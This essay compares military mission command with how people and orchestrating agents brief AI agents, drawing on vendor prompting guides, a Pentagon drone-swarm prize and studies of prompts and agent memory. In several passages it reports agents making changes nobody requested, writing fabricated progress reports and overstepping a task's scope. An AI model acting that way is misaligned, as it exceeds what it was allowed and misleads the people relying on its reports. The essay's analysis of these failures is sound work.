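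Researchers cite sources other than mission command. *SearchSwarm* (2026), about training models to delegate, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* both cite a 1998 theory of delegation by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) draws on economists' work on incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that no contract covers every contingency. An engineer at one of these companies may well have read a field manual, but similar advice is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who delegates work and can't foresee everything faces the same problem as the Prussian general staff.

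### The Pentagon's prize for plain-language orders

The US military has openly borrowed from its own doctrine. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley, launched a competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles. The competition offers up to $100 million (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026).

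The Pentagon wanted to stop relying on a specially trained operator for each drone or robot boat. Breaking Defense reported that it wanted any servicemember to be able to give orders in plain English. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) describes the prize as a shift from buying drones in bulk to commanding mixed groups of them from different makers. Companies had until 25 January to apply and would then go through a series of short, increasingly difficult development rounds. A company that failed a round would be eliminated, and no new company could join after the first round. Those that succeeded would move straight to contracts.

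Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the autonomous warfare group, wanted commanders to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus like those in Playbook. His list is similar to Miller's five kinds of instruction, and it also leaves out the purpose. A fleet could receive all four items and have no way to detect that its task had become pointless. Donovan did want the human to always understand what the system is doing and why.

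Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that language-model agents are the obvious way to build such a system, and perhaps the only one, but that armies shouldn't use them for some of this work. An agent has to interpret an order given in plain language. If it is told to maintain air superiority over a sector, it might set sub-goals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, then reorder these goals when a new aircraft appears on radar. It might choose which sensors to use and which reports to believe. By the time a person approves a strike, the agent has already made many of the judgements that matter, so in Davidovic's view the approval no longer amounts to the human judgement that proposed international rules require.

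Her objection applies to agents that fuse intelligence or manage a battle where people may die, so it mostly wouldn't apply to a fleet that only delivers fuel. She also acknowledges that it was unclear how far armies had got in using agents for intelligence or battle management. Within those limits, it is a serious objection to applying mission command to machines, because mission command gives subordinates the freedom to interpret orders, and the Army gives that freedom to officers whose competence it keeps reassessing.

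### What the companies ask users to write

Anthropic comes closest to asking for a commander's intent. Its guide to Claude Fable 5 includes a template under the heading "Give the reason, not only the request". The user states the larger task, who it is for and what the result will let them do before making the request. The shop owner might write that the shop makes a backup every night, that tonight's needs 200 GB of space to finish, and that with this in mind the agent should clear out old logs. Anthropic says that a model given the reason can connect the task to relevant information instead of guessing. It recommends this especially for long-running agents that draw on several strands of work, but gives no figures for the improvement.

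The company's general guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, applies the same idea to individual rules. Its poor example is an instruction never to use ellipses. The better one adds that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Anthropic notes that the model can generalise from the explanation. It would presumably also avoid tables, which no engine reads well, and could recognise that the rule no longer applied if the user asked for a printed copy.

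OpenAI's prompt template for GPT-5.5 has sections for the model's role and personality, the goal, success criteria, constraints, output format and stopping rules. In one example, the goal is to resolve a customer's issue. Success means the agent bases its decision on the company's policy and the customer's account, takes any permitted action before replying, and asks for the smallest missing piece of information if it can't decide. OpenAI reserves words like "always" and "never" for rules with no exceptions and recommends decision rules for everything else.

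The template has no place for the reason for the task. Neither does the shorter one for Codex, which consists of goal, context, constraints and "done when", with context meaning relevant files, documents, examples and error messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide offers a standing instruction for the model to infer the user's intent from the request and the earlier conversation. That can work when there are clues to find. An agent told to delete old logs might find the 2 a.m. backup in the server's schedule if it looks, but it won't learn from the schedule that the owner would rather lose the backup than a payment record.

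Google's advice is more general. Its *Prompt design strategies* asks for clear instructions, constraints, a response format, examples and any information the model needs. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* starts with general instructions that describe the preferred outcome. Google's slides on prompting separate the goal, also labelled "Mission", from the task, also labelled "Steps". This is about as close as any of these documents comes to military vocabulary, and "mission" here is only another name for a goal. Schmid's *Gemini 3 Prompting*, a guide on a personal website, adds two checks that an officer would recognise: the model should stop and ask if information is missing, and it should make sure its answer meets the user's intent as well as their literal words.

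| Part of the brief | Army | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Mission and objective | The request | Goal | Goal |
| Reason | Purpose, and the intent of the headquarters above | The larger task, who it is for and what it enables | No separate place | No separate place |
| Result | End state | Desired output, stated specifically | Success criteria, or "done when" | Preferred outcome and format |
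| Limits | Constraints | What the agent should and shouldn't do | Constraints, including side effects | Constraints |
| Stopping point | Usually left to the end state | Pause before destructive acts, changes of scope, or when only the user has the answer | When to retry, ask, abstain or stop | None in the general guide |

Armies write much less about stopping than AI companies do. A captain who has blocked the road doesn't need to be told to go no further, but an agent may continue past its task or stop halfway through. The wording of the goal also matters more for an agent. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex's Goal mode uses the text of the goal as both the opening instruction and the test of completion, so the shop owner's original one-line order would make a poor goal.

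One detail in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* suggests that a plain description of the situation can have some of the effect of a rule. The guide provides a long block of instructions to keep the model from stopping too early on unattended jobs. Much of the effect comes from the opening sentence, which states that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. An army order would put that information under "situation". A drawback of the block is that it can also make the model less likely to ask about an ambiguous request.

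### How an orchestrator briefs its subagents

Agents also write briefs for other agents. Marshall describes Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent running on Claude Opus breaks a query into parts for subagents running on Claude Sonnet. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes a similar arrangement for office work, in which each subagent is a separate instance of the model.

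The main reason to delegate to subagents is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A subagent starts with a nearly empty window, fills it with its own reading and returns only its conclusions, so the rest takes up no space in the orchestrator's window. According to *SearchSwarm*, the orchestrator has to judge when to delegate, where to draw the boundaries of each part, what context a subagent needs to work alone, and how to combine the results. Choosing the context is hard because the subagent hasn't read what the orchestrator has, and may need information that the orchestrator leaves out as too obvious to mention.

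The companies give more advice on when to delegate than on what to write in a brief. OpenAI suggests giving subagents bounded work, such as exploring code, running tests or sorting through problems. Its GPT-6 guide supplies wording to make the model delegate more readily and to keep messages between agents legible, but it doesn't list what a subagent's brief should contain. Anthropic recommends subagents for independent work that can run in parallel, and advises against them when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. It also has the orchestrator intervene when a subagent lacks relevant context. This is sensible, but it happens only after the subagent has started work, and an orchestrator that left the payment records out of the brief may not detect the omission.

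Marshall cites a University of California, Berkeley, study of more than 1,600 runs by seven multi-agent systems. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 87 per cent across the systems. Marshall says 68 per cent of the failures arose before the work began or after it ended, and concludes that either nobody had told the agents what the work was or nobody had checked it. This interpretation supports careful briefing, but it doesn't distinguish a missing purpose from other missing details. The study also dates from 2025, when models were much weaker.

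A subagent often runs on a cheaper model than its orchestrator, which affects how much the brief must spell out. The software developer Willison (2026) told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to choose a less powerful model for each coding task and run it as a subagent. Wolfe would trust only the most capable models with an intent alone. He thinks Sonnet needs close supervision and Haiku, Anthropic's smallest current model, should work only from explicit instructions. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* similarly distinguishes models that reason at length before answering from faster ones that benefit from being told how to do a task. If they are right, a user may be able to use mission command with the orchestrator, giving it only an aim, but the orchestrator would then have to turn that aim into detailed orders for a subagent that can't be trusted to work out the steps.

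### Losing the purpose between two levels

*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) formalizes this chain. A user gives a task, *x*, to a principal agent, which may pass an instruction, *d*, to a subordinate. The principal can pass on nothing, all of *x*, or a changed version that splits the task, leaves out context or rephrases the intent. The subordinate sees only *d*, not the user's words or the principal's reasoning, so it can't tell what the principal left out. The researchers also put the principal under pressure, for example with a deadline.

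Nobody has to be careless for the purpose to disappear. Suppose the shop owner gives an orchestrator the short brief for the backup, including its warning about payment records. The orchestrator checks the disk, works out that it needs another 160 GB, and writes to a subagent:

> Delete files ending in ".log" that are more than 30 days old, largest first, until you have freed 160 GB. Report the total.

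This is a clear order with a correct figure and a stopping point. It also covers the payment program's transaction records. The subagent deletes them and reports 160 GB, and the orchestrator tells the owner that the disk is ready. Both reports are true. A better brief is about twice as long:

> The shop's backup needs 200 GB free at 2 a.m. The owner would rather the backup failed than lose a payment record or take the shop offline. Your part is to free 160 GB from logs more than 30 days old, largest first. If you can't tell what a file holds, keep it and report its name.

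The Army's rule that soldiers two levels down should know the intent guards against this loss. The same rule would cover a subagent, which is two levels below the user, but it might not cover an agent below that. One of OpenAI's sample instructions for GPT-6 encourages every agent to delegate, "no matter if you are the root or subagent", which can add a third or fourth level below the user. An orchestrator can easily copy the user's exact words into every brief, which is harder for a headquarters with a radio.

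Marshall, by contrast, writes that a battalion's soldiers each have a narrow task, clear limits, a defined end state and "no need to understand the division commander's strategy". That is fair for a rifleman, who is many levels below the division commander, but the subagent in the shop is closer to a captain whose brigade commander wants the road kept open for ambulances.

The orchestrator may have better reasons to withhold information. The user's request may contain private details that a subagent doesn't need. A subagent that knows the wider purpose may also try to serve it in ways nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes fixes nearby code or extends behaviour that the task didn't mention. The orchestrator can reduce this risk by stating the limits of the subagent's task along with the purpose, as the longer brief does.

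A single agent can also lose track of the purpose. When a long session has nearly filled the context window, the software replaces the conversation with a summary from which the model continues, so the agent is in effect briefing its own successor. Anthropic instructs the model to keep whatever the user requested, decided or ruled out "stated exactly" in the summary, and to condense its own reasoning much further. This precision matters because small losses accumulate. If each summary had a 95 per cent chance of preserving a given constraint, the constraint would have about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten summaries.

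### Experiments on purpose, reasons and steps

The argument for stating the purpose is that agents make better decisions when they know it. The cleanest test would be to give the same agents the same tasks, changing only whether the brief includes the purpose, and then to change the situation partway through, as Winner and colleagues did with people. The experiments below make similar comparisons, and their results are mixed.

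Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that the company removed more than 80 per cent of Claude Code's standing instructions for its Opus 5 and Fable 5 models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One old rule was to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. Earlier models had needed this rule because their comments were so often wrong, but it failed when complicated code needed a longer explanation or the user asked for one. Shihipar also found requests that contained both an instruction to provide appropriate documentation and a ban on comments. The new rule is to match the surrounding code.

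This is good evidence that strong models no longer need many of the old rules, at least for coding, but weaker evidence for mission command. The company made several changes at once, and it moved some procedures into files that the agent loads when needed instead of deleting them. The new rule on comments describes a result but gives no reason for it. Shihipar doesn't report the number of tasks or the margin of error. Some of the strict wording was there to prevent rare disasters such as deleting files, and an ordinary coding test could easily miss a small increase in these.

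*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested the opposite change, adding steps. Agents planned experiments to decide between hypotheses and had to identify the right one in the fifth round. The researchers compared a standard prompt with explicit four-step instructions on nine models. With the four-step instructions, scores for predicting experimental results rose in all nine. Scores for designing experiments that could separate the hypotheses changed less, and not always in the same direction. Accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and all nine 95 per cent confidence intervals included zero. The researchers point out that this shows neither that the steps helped nor that the two prompts were equally good.

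The correlations suggest a possible explanation. Among the models given the four steps, those that designed better experiments were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between the quality of predictions and accuracy was 0.59, with an interval that included zero. The steps may therefore have improved the part of the work that mattered less for accuracy, though nine models are too few to be confident of that.

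Another experiment supports giving agents detailed instructions. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) tested whether agents use what they come across. Adding an instruction to explore before acting raised the share of tasks solved per attempt by an average of 2.57 percentage points across three benchmarks, and by 2.96 points on versions with a solution planted in the agent's surroundings. On one benchmark, Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing computer commands, the researchers then tried increasingly directive prompts with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, making ten attempts at each task. The agent did best with the most directive prompt, which required it to investigate every file it discovered before continuing, solving 44.5 per cent of the ordinary tasks and 55.9 per cent of those with a planted solution.

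The instruction to read every file prescribes a step, but it leaves the solution open and gives the agent more information. A captain might receive a similar order to reconnoitre both banks before choosing where to block the road. The result comes from one model that is well behind the current best, and a stronger one might read the files unprompted. Even so, it is evidence against the view that less instruction is always better.

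Limits on scope seem to do little harm. Anthropic wrote an instruction telling Claude Fable 5.1 to report existing bugs instead of fixing them, to follow the most direct reading of an ambiguous request, and to add permanent tests only where the task or the project calls for them. Anthropic reports that unrequested additions then fell substantially, with no measurable change in task success, but it again gives no numbers.

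Stopping rules also affect how agents behave. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave agents impossible tasks and the same seven possible actions, but under two sets of instructions. One set told the agent to stop if the tests it had to pass were logically flawed, and the other left open how the task should end. Claude Fable normally referred the problem to a human and then stopped, but under the explicit rule it tended to stop without referring it. Other models responded differently. For Fable, the rule worked as written but removed the message to a human, which many users would have valued more than the stop itself. A stopping rule should therefore specify whom to tell as well as when to stop.

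None of these experiments compares agents given only a rule with agents given the same rule and its reason, so they can't establish whether Anthropic's explanation of the ellipses helps. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* offers a method that could help test this, which is to give a model the same intent in many different wordings and measure how much its answers depend on the wording. A model that passes could still misunderstand what the user wants in the same way each time.

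A direct test would need four briefs for each task: the bare request, the request with its purpose, the request with steps, and the request with both. It would also need a fifth, with an irrelevant sentence as long as the purpose, in case any extra text changes the result. In half of the runs, something would go wrong that the steps didn't cover. If the military model holds for agents, the purpose should help mainly in those runs, and steps alone should help mainly in the others. To distinguish success rates of 50 and 60 per cent with the usual statistical standards takes roughly

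n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

runs for each brief. Those runs should cover many different tasks, because ten attempts at one task reveal less than single attempts at ten. For an AI company, a few thousand runs is a modest experiment.

### When detailed steps are the better brief

Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes the choice as a balance, because the model keeps following overly specific instructions when it should change course, and fills the gaps in overly vague ones with common practice that may not suit the task. All three companies allow for step-by-step instructions in some cases. Anthropic recommends a numbered list when order or completeness matters, and OpenAI advises against step-by-step guidance in its notes on GPT-5.5 "unless the exact path matters".

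How an agent reaches its goal matters most when a mistake is hard to undo. An agent moving customer records to a new database should copy the old one, check that the copy opens, and only then change anything. It could reach the same end state without the copy, and nobody would notice the difference until something failed. Spelling out the steps also makes sense when several agents depend on one another's timing, as units do in a river crossing. It suits weaker models too, and routine jobs that have already gone well many times.

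Some procedures are useful because they check the agent's account of its work. In its guide to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has the model compare every claim in a progress report with the result of an action it took. In Anthropic's tests, this check nearly eliminated fabricated reports, even on tasks designed to produce them. A statement of purpose would be a poor substitute, since an agent can know why the owner wants a backup and still report it finished when it isn't.

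Anthropic supplies a block of rules on payments for developers to copy word for word. Under one rule, the model must not send money even when a person says they have approved it, but should prepare the request and leave a person to release the payment. Anthropic warns that the block does not enforce the rules, and that developers should also require approval for each use of any tool that can move money. An agent that must never pay should not have such a tool.

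The same guide describes how this rule can go wrong. In some systems, the agent's only payment tool sends a request to a person and waits for approval. The rule forbids the agent to use this tool, so the person never gets a request to approve. Anthropic tells developers of such systems to add a separate tool for requesting payments, or to leave out the two sentences that cause the problem. An agent that knew the reason for the rule might have worked out that a tool that waits for approval is harmless. But it might also convince itself to make a harmful exception, and with other people's money, a missed payment is usually easier to fix than one that shouldn't have been made.

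## The shared training and unwritten knowledge that a short brief relies on

An army order can be short because its readers already know most of what it leaves out. Colonel Bernd Horn gives an example in Stouffer and Farley's volume. In August 1994, the Canadian commander of the UN mission in Rwanda heard reports of mass killings in the south-east. He was short of troops, so he sent one airborne platoon of fewer than 40 soldiers. Their orders were to reassure people with their presence and to find out whether the reports were true. They patrolled so constantly, by vehicle and on foot, that local officials thought the Canadians had deployed one or two companies. Villagers who had fled began to come home.

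Presumably the platoon already knew how to run a patrol, when it could open fire, and that it shouldn't loot empty houses. An agent given an equally short brief has to get that kind of background from somewhere else.

### Explicit, implicit and common intent

A theory by two Canadian defence scientists, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, accounts for how so short an order can work. In their chapter of *The Operational Art* (2006), they define intent as an aim "with all of its associated connotations". Explicit intent is the part the commander states, including any later explanations. Implicit intent is the part the commander leaves unsaid to save time and assumes that subordinates understand. The success of the operation depends on how much of both they share, which Pigeau and McCann call common intent:

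common intent = shared explicit intent + relevant shared implicit intent

Stewart describes their picture of it as an iceberg, with the order as the small part above the water and everything soldiers use to interpret the order below. Bryant, Blais and Baranski, also in Stouffer and Farley's volume, explain that the hidden part has three layers. Personal experience, such as knowing how a particular sergeant likes a patrol to run, is nearest the surface. The military layer of doctrine and tradition is below that, and the values of the society the soldiers grew up in are at the bottom.

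An order can therefore be short only where commander and subordinates share the implicit part. A commander who doubts that soldiers have understood the aim can explain it again. Doubts about whether they hold the same principles are much harder to deal with, because the commander must then also list what not to do, and unacceptable solutions greatly outnumber acceptable ones. The shop owner could list a few good ways to free 200 GB of disk space, but nobody could list all the bad ones, which include uninstalling the web server, deleting the product photographs and emptying the staff mailboxes.

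Besides shared knowledge, subordinates need similar reasoning ability, because someone who knows all the right principles still has to find a solution quickly when the commander is away. They also need to want the mission to succeed, since anyone can follow the letter of an order and ignore its spirit. *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (Pigeau and McCann, 2002) gives the example of a work-to-rule, in which workers in a dispute do only what their written duties require. Production slows down because the firm had been relying on their goodwill to solve the small problems that no rule covers. An agent that does exactly what its brief says can slow work in the same way, even when there is no dispute.

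Commanders seem to adjust how much they say. The researcher Peder Beausang asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders with experience of coalition operations to graph the effort they would put into making their intent clear over a twelve-month operation. Most drew a high line for the first four to six months and then a steep fall. Pigeau and McCann think the effort fell because the commanders grew confident that subordinates were interpreting them correctly. The graphs can't show whether that confidence was justified. In Shattuck's study, company commanders who had served longer under their superiors matched them no more often, so some of the Canadians and Swedes may have reduced their effort too soon.

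The theory is only partly tested. Bryant and colleagues warn in Stouffer and Farley's volume that it can become circular, because researchers who recognise common intent only by a unit's good performance can't then use it to explain that performance. They also see no evidence that the three layers influence people in the proportions the drawing shows. The underlying idea has better support. Many experiments on conversation have found that people rely on what they know the listener knows and leave it unsaid, although few of these experiments took place in organisations as large as an army.

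### A reserve for when the orders no longer apply

Much of what soldiers know is irrelevant to today's task, but it may matter tomorrow. Stewart explored this in *Mission command: Elasticity, equilibrium, culture, and intent* (2006). He treats the unused part of a force's shared knowledge as a reserve and supposes that there is a minimum level of common intent, below which the risk of inappropriate or uncoordinated action becomes unacceptable. He drew curves without numbers and left open how anyone would measure the minimum. Some invented figures, with the minimum set at 70, show how the argument works:

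| | Force trained for mission command | Force used to detailed orders |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit intent | 30 | 65 |
| Implicit intent in use | 50 | 15 |
| Common intent at the start | 80 | 80 |
| Reserve of implicit intent | 30 | 10 |
| Common intent after the orders stop applying | 80 | 25 |

Both forces do equally well while the plan holds. When an unexpected opening makes the orders irrelevant, explicit intent falls to zero. The force trained for mission command draws on its reserve of unwritten knowledge and stays above the minimum, while the other has to wait for new orders and may miss the opportunity.

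Stewart's other case, in which a force trained for combat has to switch to peacekeeping, is less favourable to mission command. Much of what the soldiers share no longer fits the situation. If their relevant implicit intent falls to 15, reserve included, their common intent drops to 45, and headquarters has to make up the difference with detailed instructions by radio until they have learned the new job. A very knowledgeable agent can be in this position from the start, because general knowledge counts towards common intent only where it is relevant to the task and the user shares it.

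Armies take years to build up shared training and unwritten knowledge, and Stewart doubts that an army can acquire them by rewriting its doctrine. A two-star officer he and his colleagues interviewed said that if you try mission command on people who don't understand it or are uneasy with it, "you are likely to have chaos". The officer thought this was why coalitions generally fall back on detailed orders.

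### Imparting presence

Shattuck called the way a commander builds the personal layer "imparting presence", meaning developing subordinates' judgement until they respond as the commander would in their place.

He recommends that commanders start on their first day. They should say openly what they value, both in barracks and in the field, and reward people accordingly. They should set limits within which subordinates may act as they like, and explain both their decisions and how they reached them. Frequent social and professional contact lets subordinates learn how their commander thinks. Commanders should also keep checking that everyone means the same thing by the same words, and give some people more latitude than others.

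Pigeau and McCann's ideal of complete common intent makes Stewart's worry about stifled creativity concrete. They write in *The Operational Art* that this ideal would require a unit of clones of the commander, which they dismiss as unrealistic. An orchestrator and its subagents can come close to being clones if they all run on the same model, but they are clones of one another, and none of them has worked in the owner's shop. When one misreads the owner, the others are likely to make the same mistake, whereas in a group of officers somebody might object.

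The owner can do some of what Shattuck recommends, such as explaining decisions and correcting the agent's work. These explanations and corrections last only if somebody writes them down where the agent will read them next time.

### Freestone's case against giving agents orders in English

Pigeau and McCann assume that people are talking to other people. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Freestone (2026) argues, first on evolutionary grounds, that ordinary language is a poor medium for commanding machines. Bees that direct their sisters to pollen share interests with them, so their signals contain little deception. A threatened cat, by contrast, arches its back to look bigger than it is. Human language developed among people who both cooperated and competed, and Freestone infers that it suits neither perfectly honest nor perfectly false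 signals.

Language also saves effort by leaving things out. Freestone's example is "She didn't like those and we all know why." Anyone in the room understands it at once, and anyone outside has no idea who she is, what she disliked or why. He compares four ways of communicating:

| | Complexity | Ambiguity | Reliance on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal signals | Low | Usually high | None |
| Ordinary language | High | Always some | Heavy |
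| Military communications | High | Reduced by training and convention | Less, but still some |
| Programming languages | High | Minimal | None |

Over centuries, armies have moved their speech down this table by adopting a standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders, call signs, and brevity codes in which a word stands for a longer message. The receiver reads a message back so that the sender can catch mistakes. Freestone compares the result to a language halfway between ordinary speech and a programming language. It still relies on much that soldiers already know, and misunderstandings happen, sometimes with catastrophic results.

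A programmer, by contrast, has to anticipate and state everything the computer will need. From the 1960s, many programmers hoped that people would be able to program in plain English, and Freestone blames the failure of that hope on ambiguity and missing context. He would let soldiers use language models for low-stakes work such as summarising, querying and translating. He advises against using them for tasks that need high levels of trust or autonomous decisions, and thinks this would hold even if they followed language as reliably as people do.

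Part of the history now looks dated, because users brief Codex and Claude Code in ordinary English and get working programs. But ordinary English is still ambiguous. When an instruction is missing, a conventional program often stops with an error that alerts the programmer, while an agent can choose the most likely meaning and continue, so its user may discover the gap only from the result.

The comparison with programming languages is also weaker than it seems. Programming languages avoid ambiguity by requiring the author to foresee every case, but mission command exists for the cases that nobody foresaw. If the captain's bridge is down, a program that never mentions fords is no better than an order that never mentions them. Freestone's argument that the meaning of an order in English depends on what the reader already knows is stronger, but his list of safe tasks is open to the same objection.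 A summary for a commander is no longer a low-stakes task if it leaves out a minefield, and the model needs information about the commander's priorities to identify the minefield as something to include.

### What Miller calls the backplane

Engineers of earlier machines ran into the same gap. In Playbook, the shared task model held what any pilot would know about a mission, but nothing about the world outside it. Miller calls that wider knowledge the "backplane", a set of rules, priorities and customs behind every instruction. A football captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot opposing players, even though shooting them would make a long pass easier to complete, and the rule book doesn't mention guns either. The backplane also helps people improvise when a plan fails. A quarterback who can't get the pass away may run with the ball, because everyone knows the team wants to gain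 ground.

Machines lack most of this shared knowledge, but Miller points out that engineers already build in small pieces of it. A drone that loses its control signal flies back to a set point, and it alerts its operator when it has only enough fuel to get home. He wanted planning software to apply such limits before a flight too, and warn the operator if a play would use too much fuel. People expect this of a subordinate, who might say, "I can do that but I may not come back."

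These defaults are dependable because they work without any understanding of the mission. That also limits them, because somebody has to think of each one in advance. A language model can handle far more situations, and the backup shows which ones.

Suppose an auditor has asked the shop for a year of access logs, which record who signed in to the shop's system and what they changed. Every employee knows this because the owner has talked about the upcoming audit constantly for a month. Tonight the owner gives the agent the short brief: free up 200 GB by 2 a.m. so that the backup can finish, start with logs older than 30 days, lose no payment records and keep the shop online. The access logs contain no payments, so the brief doesn't protect them, but an employee would leave them alone without having to think about it.

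### General knowledge from training

A model's training on vast amounts of text takes the place of a soldier's schooling, much of the professional manual and a good part of the cultural layer. That training covers what an audit is, and probably also that auditors ask for access logs and that some businesses must keep them for years. A careful model might even raise the question of whether the logs must be kept.

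The agent doesn't know that this shop has an audit next week. Many firms delete logs after 30 days, so the owner's request looks routine, and general knowledge may make the agent more confident in the wrong action. Anthropic warns that a model fills the gaps in a vague brief with common practice.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models fill such gaps. They left requirements that users cared about out of the instructions, and the models still met 41.1 per cent of them. That is impressive for guesswork but poor for a job that depends on several unstated requirements. If a task had three such requirements and the chances were independent, an agent would meet all three about 7 per cent of the time (0.411³). Newer models surely guess better than those of early 2025. They will gain most on requirements that many users share, such as keeping an answer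 readable, and least on facts that appear in no training text, such as the date of an audit.

### The developer's written norms

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. These documents are the closest thing an agent has to doctrine and a professional code. In its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product, then the user's. It also asks the model to consider an instruction's purpose as well as its wording. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to attend to "background desiderata", the standards a user expects an answer to meet but wouldn't think to mention. Anthropic gives the example of a programmer who probably doesn't want the code switched to another programming language.

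That is close to a definition of implicit intent, and it should make an agent more inclined to look for unstated wishes. But the agent can't learn this owner's wishes from norms that have to suit millions of users. Army doctrine likewise has to suit every unit, and an army relies on regiments, commanders and local procedures to fill in the rest.

A more basic difference from doctrine is that hardly any shop owner has read the constitution of the model that cleans up the server. The battalion commander and the captain have studied the same manual, so each can predict how the other will read an order. In Pigeau and McCann's terms, the norms may be implicit for the agent, but the owner doesn't share them. An owner who doesn't know how cautious the agent is about deletion can't judge what to leave out of the brief.

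A good document does not guarantee good behaviour either. The British Army of the Second World War had sensible regulations and still fought rigidly. Training a model on its norms is more direct than giving officers written regulations, but users still have to judge the model by what it does.

### The organisation's files

A shop's documents can serve the same purpose as a unit's standing procedures. The owner might keep a page of instructions for the agent that lists the folder names, the people to contact and the files that nobody may delete. Mentioning the audit on that page would solve the problem.

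The audit is more likely to be mentioned in an email from the auditor or a note on the staff calendar. The agent may not have permission to read either. Even if it does, it needs a reason to look, and few people would search the boss's mailbox before clearing a disk. The employee doesn't need to search, because the words "access logs" are enough to remind them of the audit. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* found that a plain instruction to explore before acting raised success a little. An owner could therefore tell the agent to check recent messages for mentions of logs, but an owner who thought of that would probably remember the audit too.

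Writing everything down also has drawbacks. Many software projects now keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without such files. Agents with the files generally followed the instructions, and they explored and tested more. But overall the files did little to help them complete their tasks, and raised costs by more than 20 per cent. The researchers recommend limiting the files to minimal requirements.

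This is a fair reason to be wary of long files of general advice, which a strong model may not need. It is weaker evidence against a line such as "keep all access logs until the audit is over". Benchmarks for coding agents usually test whether the program works. Those tests wouldn't detect whether an agent had followed a local rule that has no effect on the program, so the evidence measures the drawbacks of including local knowledge better than the benefits.

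Files also go out of date. If the audit ended in the spring and nobody deleted the line, an agent might keep hundreds of gigabytes of useless logs and let the backup fail. A soldier who has just watched the auditors leave knows that the rule no longer applies.

### Memory of earlier work

Some agents can carry notes from one session to the next. These notes are the counterpart of having served together, and are the only one of these sources that could contain what Shattuck meant by presence. For example, an agent might have saved a note that its owner hates surprises, reads reports over breakfast and always wants to approve deletions in the accounts folder.

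The software has to choose what to save before anyone knows what will matter. Suppose the owner mentioned the audit in passing three weeks ago, while asking the agent to tidy a spreadsheet. A sensible summary of that session would record how the owner likes columns arranged and omit the audit, because it didn't seem useful for future spreadsheets.

Finding and updating a memory can go wrong as well. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked chat assistants 500 questions about long conversation histories. Some questions required combining information from several sessions, and others concerned facts that had since changed. Accuracy was about 30 per cent lower when assistants had to remember information across sustained interactions. The systems tested are well behind current ones, but the same kinds of error are still worth testing for, such as sending a parcel to an old address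 because the assistant missed a later change.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several messages in one conversation. Across six kinds of task, performance fell by 39 per cent on average compared with giving the complete instructions in a single message. The models tended to make early assumptions about what was missing, answer too soon and then rely on that answer even after the missing piece had arrived. Most of the loss came from inconsistency, with the same model doing well on one attempt and badly on the next.

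People also cling to first impressions, and some of Shattuck's officers stuck to their assigned missions after events had made those missions obsolete. This is a reason for the owner to put everything into one brief where possible. If the owner remembers the audit at midnight and sends a message about it, the agent may already have made a plan that depends on deleting the access logs, or may have deleted them.

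### When the model changes

Armies lose unwritten knowledge whenever an officer moves on, but the replacement has read the same doctrine and usually gets a handover, with a sergeant who stays behind and explains how things work. A developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight while the agent's name, permissions and files stay the same, so the owner may not realise anything has changed.

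Yang and colleagues found that when they changed the model or the wording of the instructions, results for underspecified prompts were twice as likely to get worse as results for fully specified ones, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20 per cent. Suppose an agent told to free up space always moved files it didn't recognise into a holding folder, and its owner came to depend on this without ever having asked for it. A new version could delete those files to free the space faster, and it wouldn't be breaking any instruction.

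Written instructions can also restrict a model too much. Anthropic's old rule against long code comments helped earlier models but hindered later ones, which needed the freedom to use their own judgment. A firm that changes models should therefore repeat its tests with its own files in place. The tests should include cases where the right action depends on something the brief doesn't mention, because the results of those cases are the most likely to have changed.

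### Could the owner just write it down?

People who expect agents to manage well with short briefs can reasonably argue that a model needs less preparation than a recruit. An army spends years training recruits who arrive knowing almost nothing about soldiering, whereas a model has already read the manuals, the accounting rules and the guides to running a server. It lacks only local knowledge, which the owner can write down once in a file that every copy of the agent has the next morning. If this is right, a few pages of text can replace the reserve that Stewart thought would take years to build.

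The reply is largely correct about general knowledge. Anthropic removed most of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models without a measurable loss on its coding tests, which suggests that those models no longer needed much of the instruction that earlier ones did. The reply is also right about stable local facts, such as which folder holds the payment records, because the owner is responsible for putting those in the agent's file.

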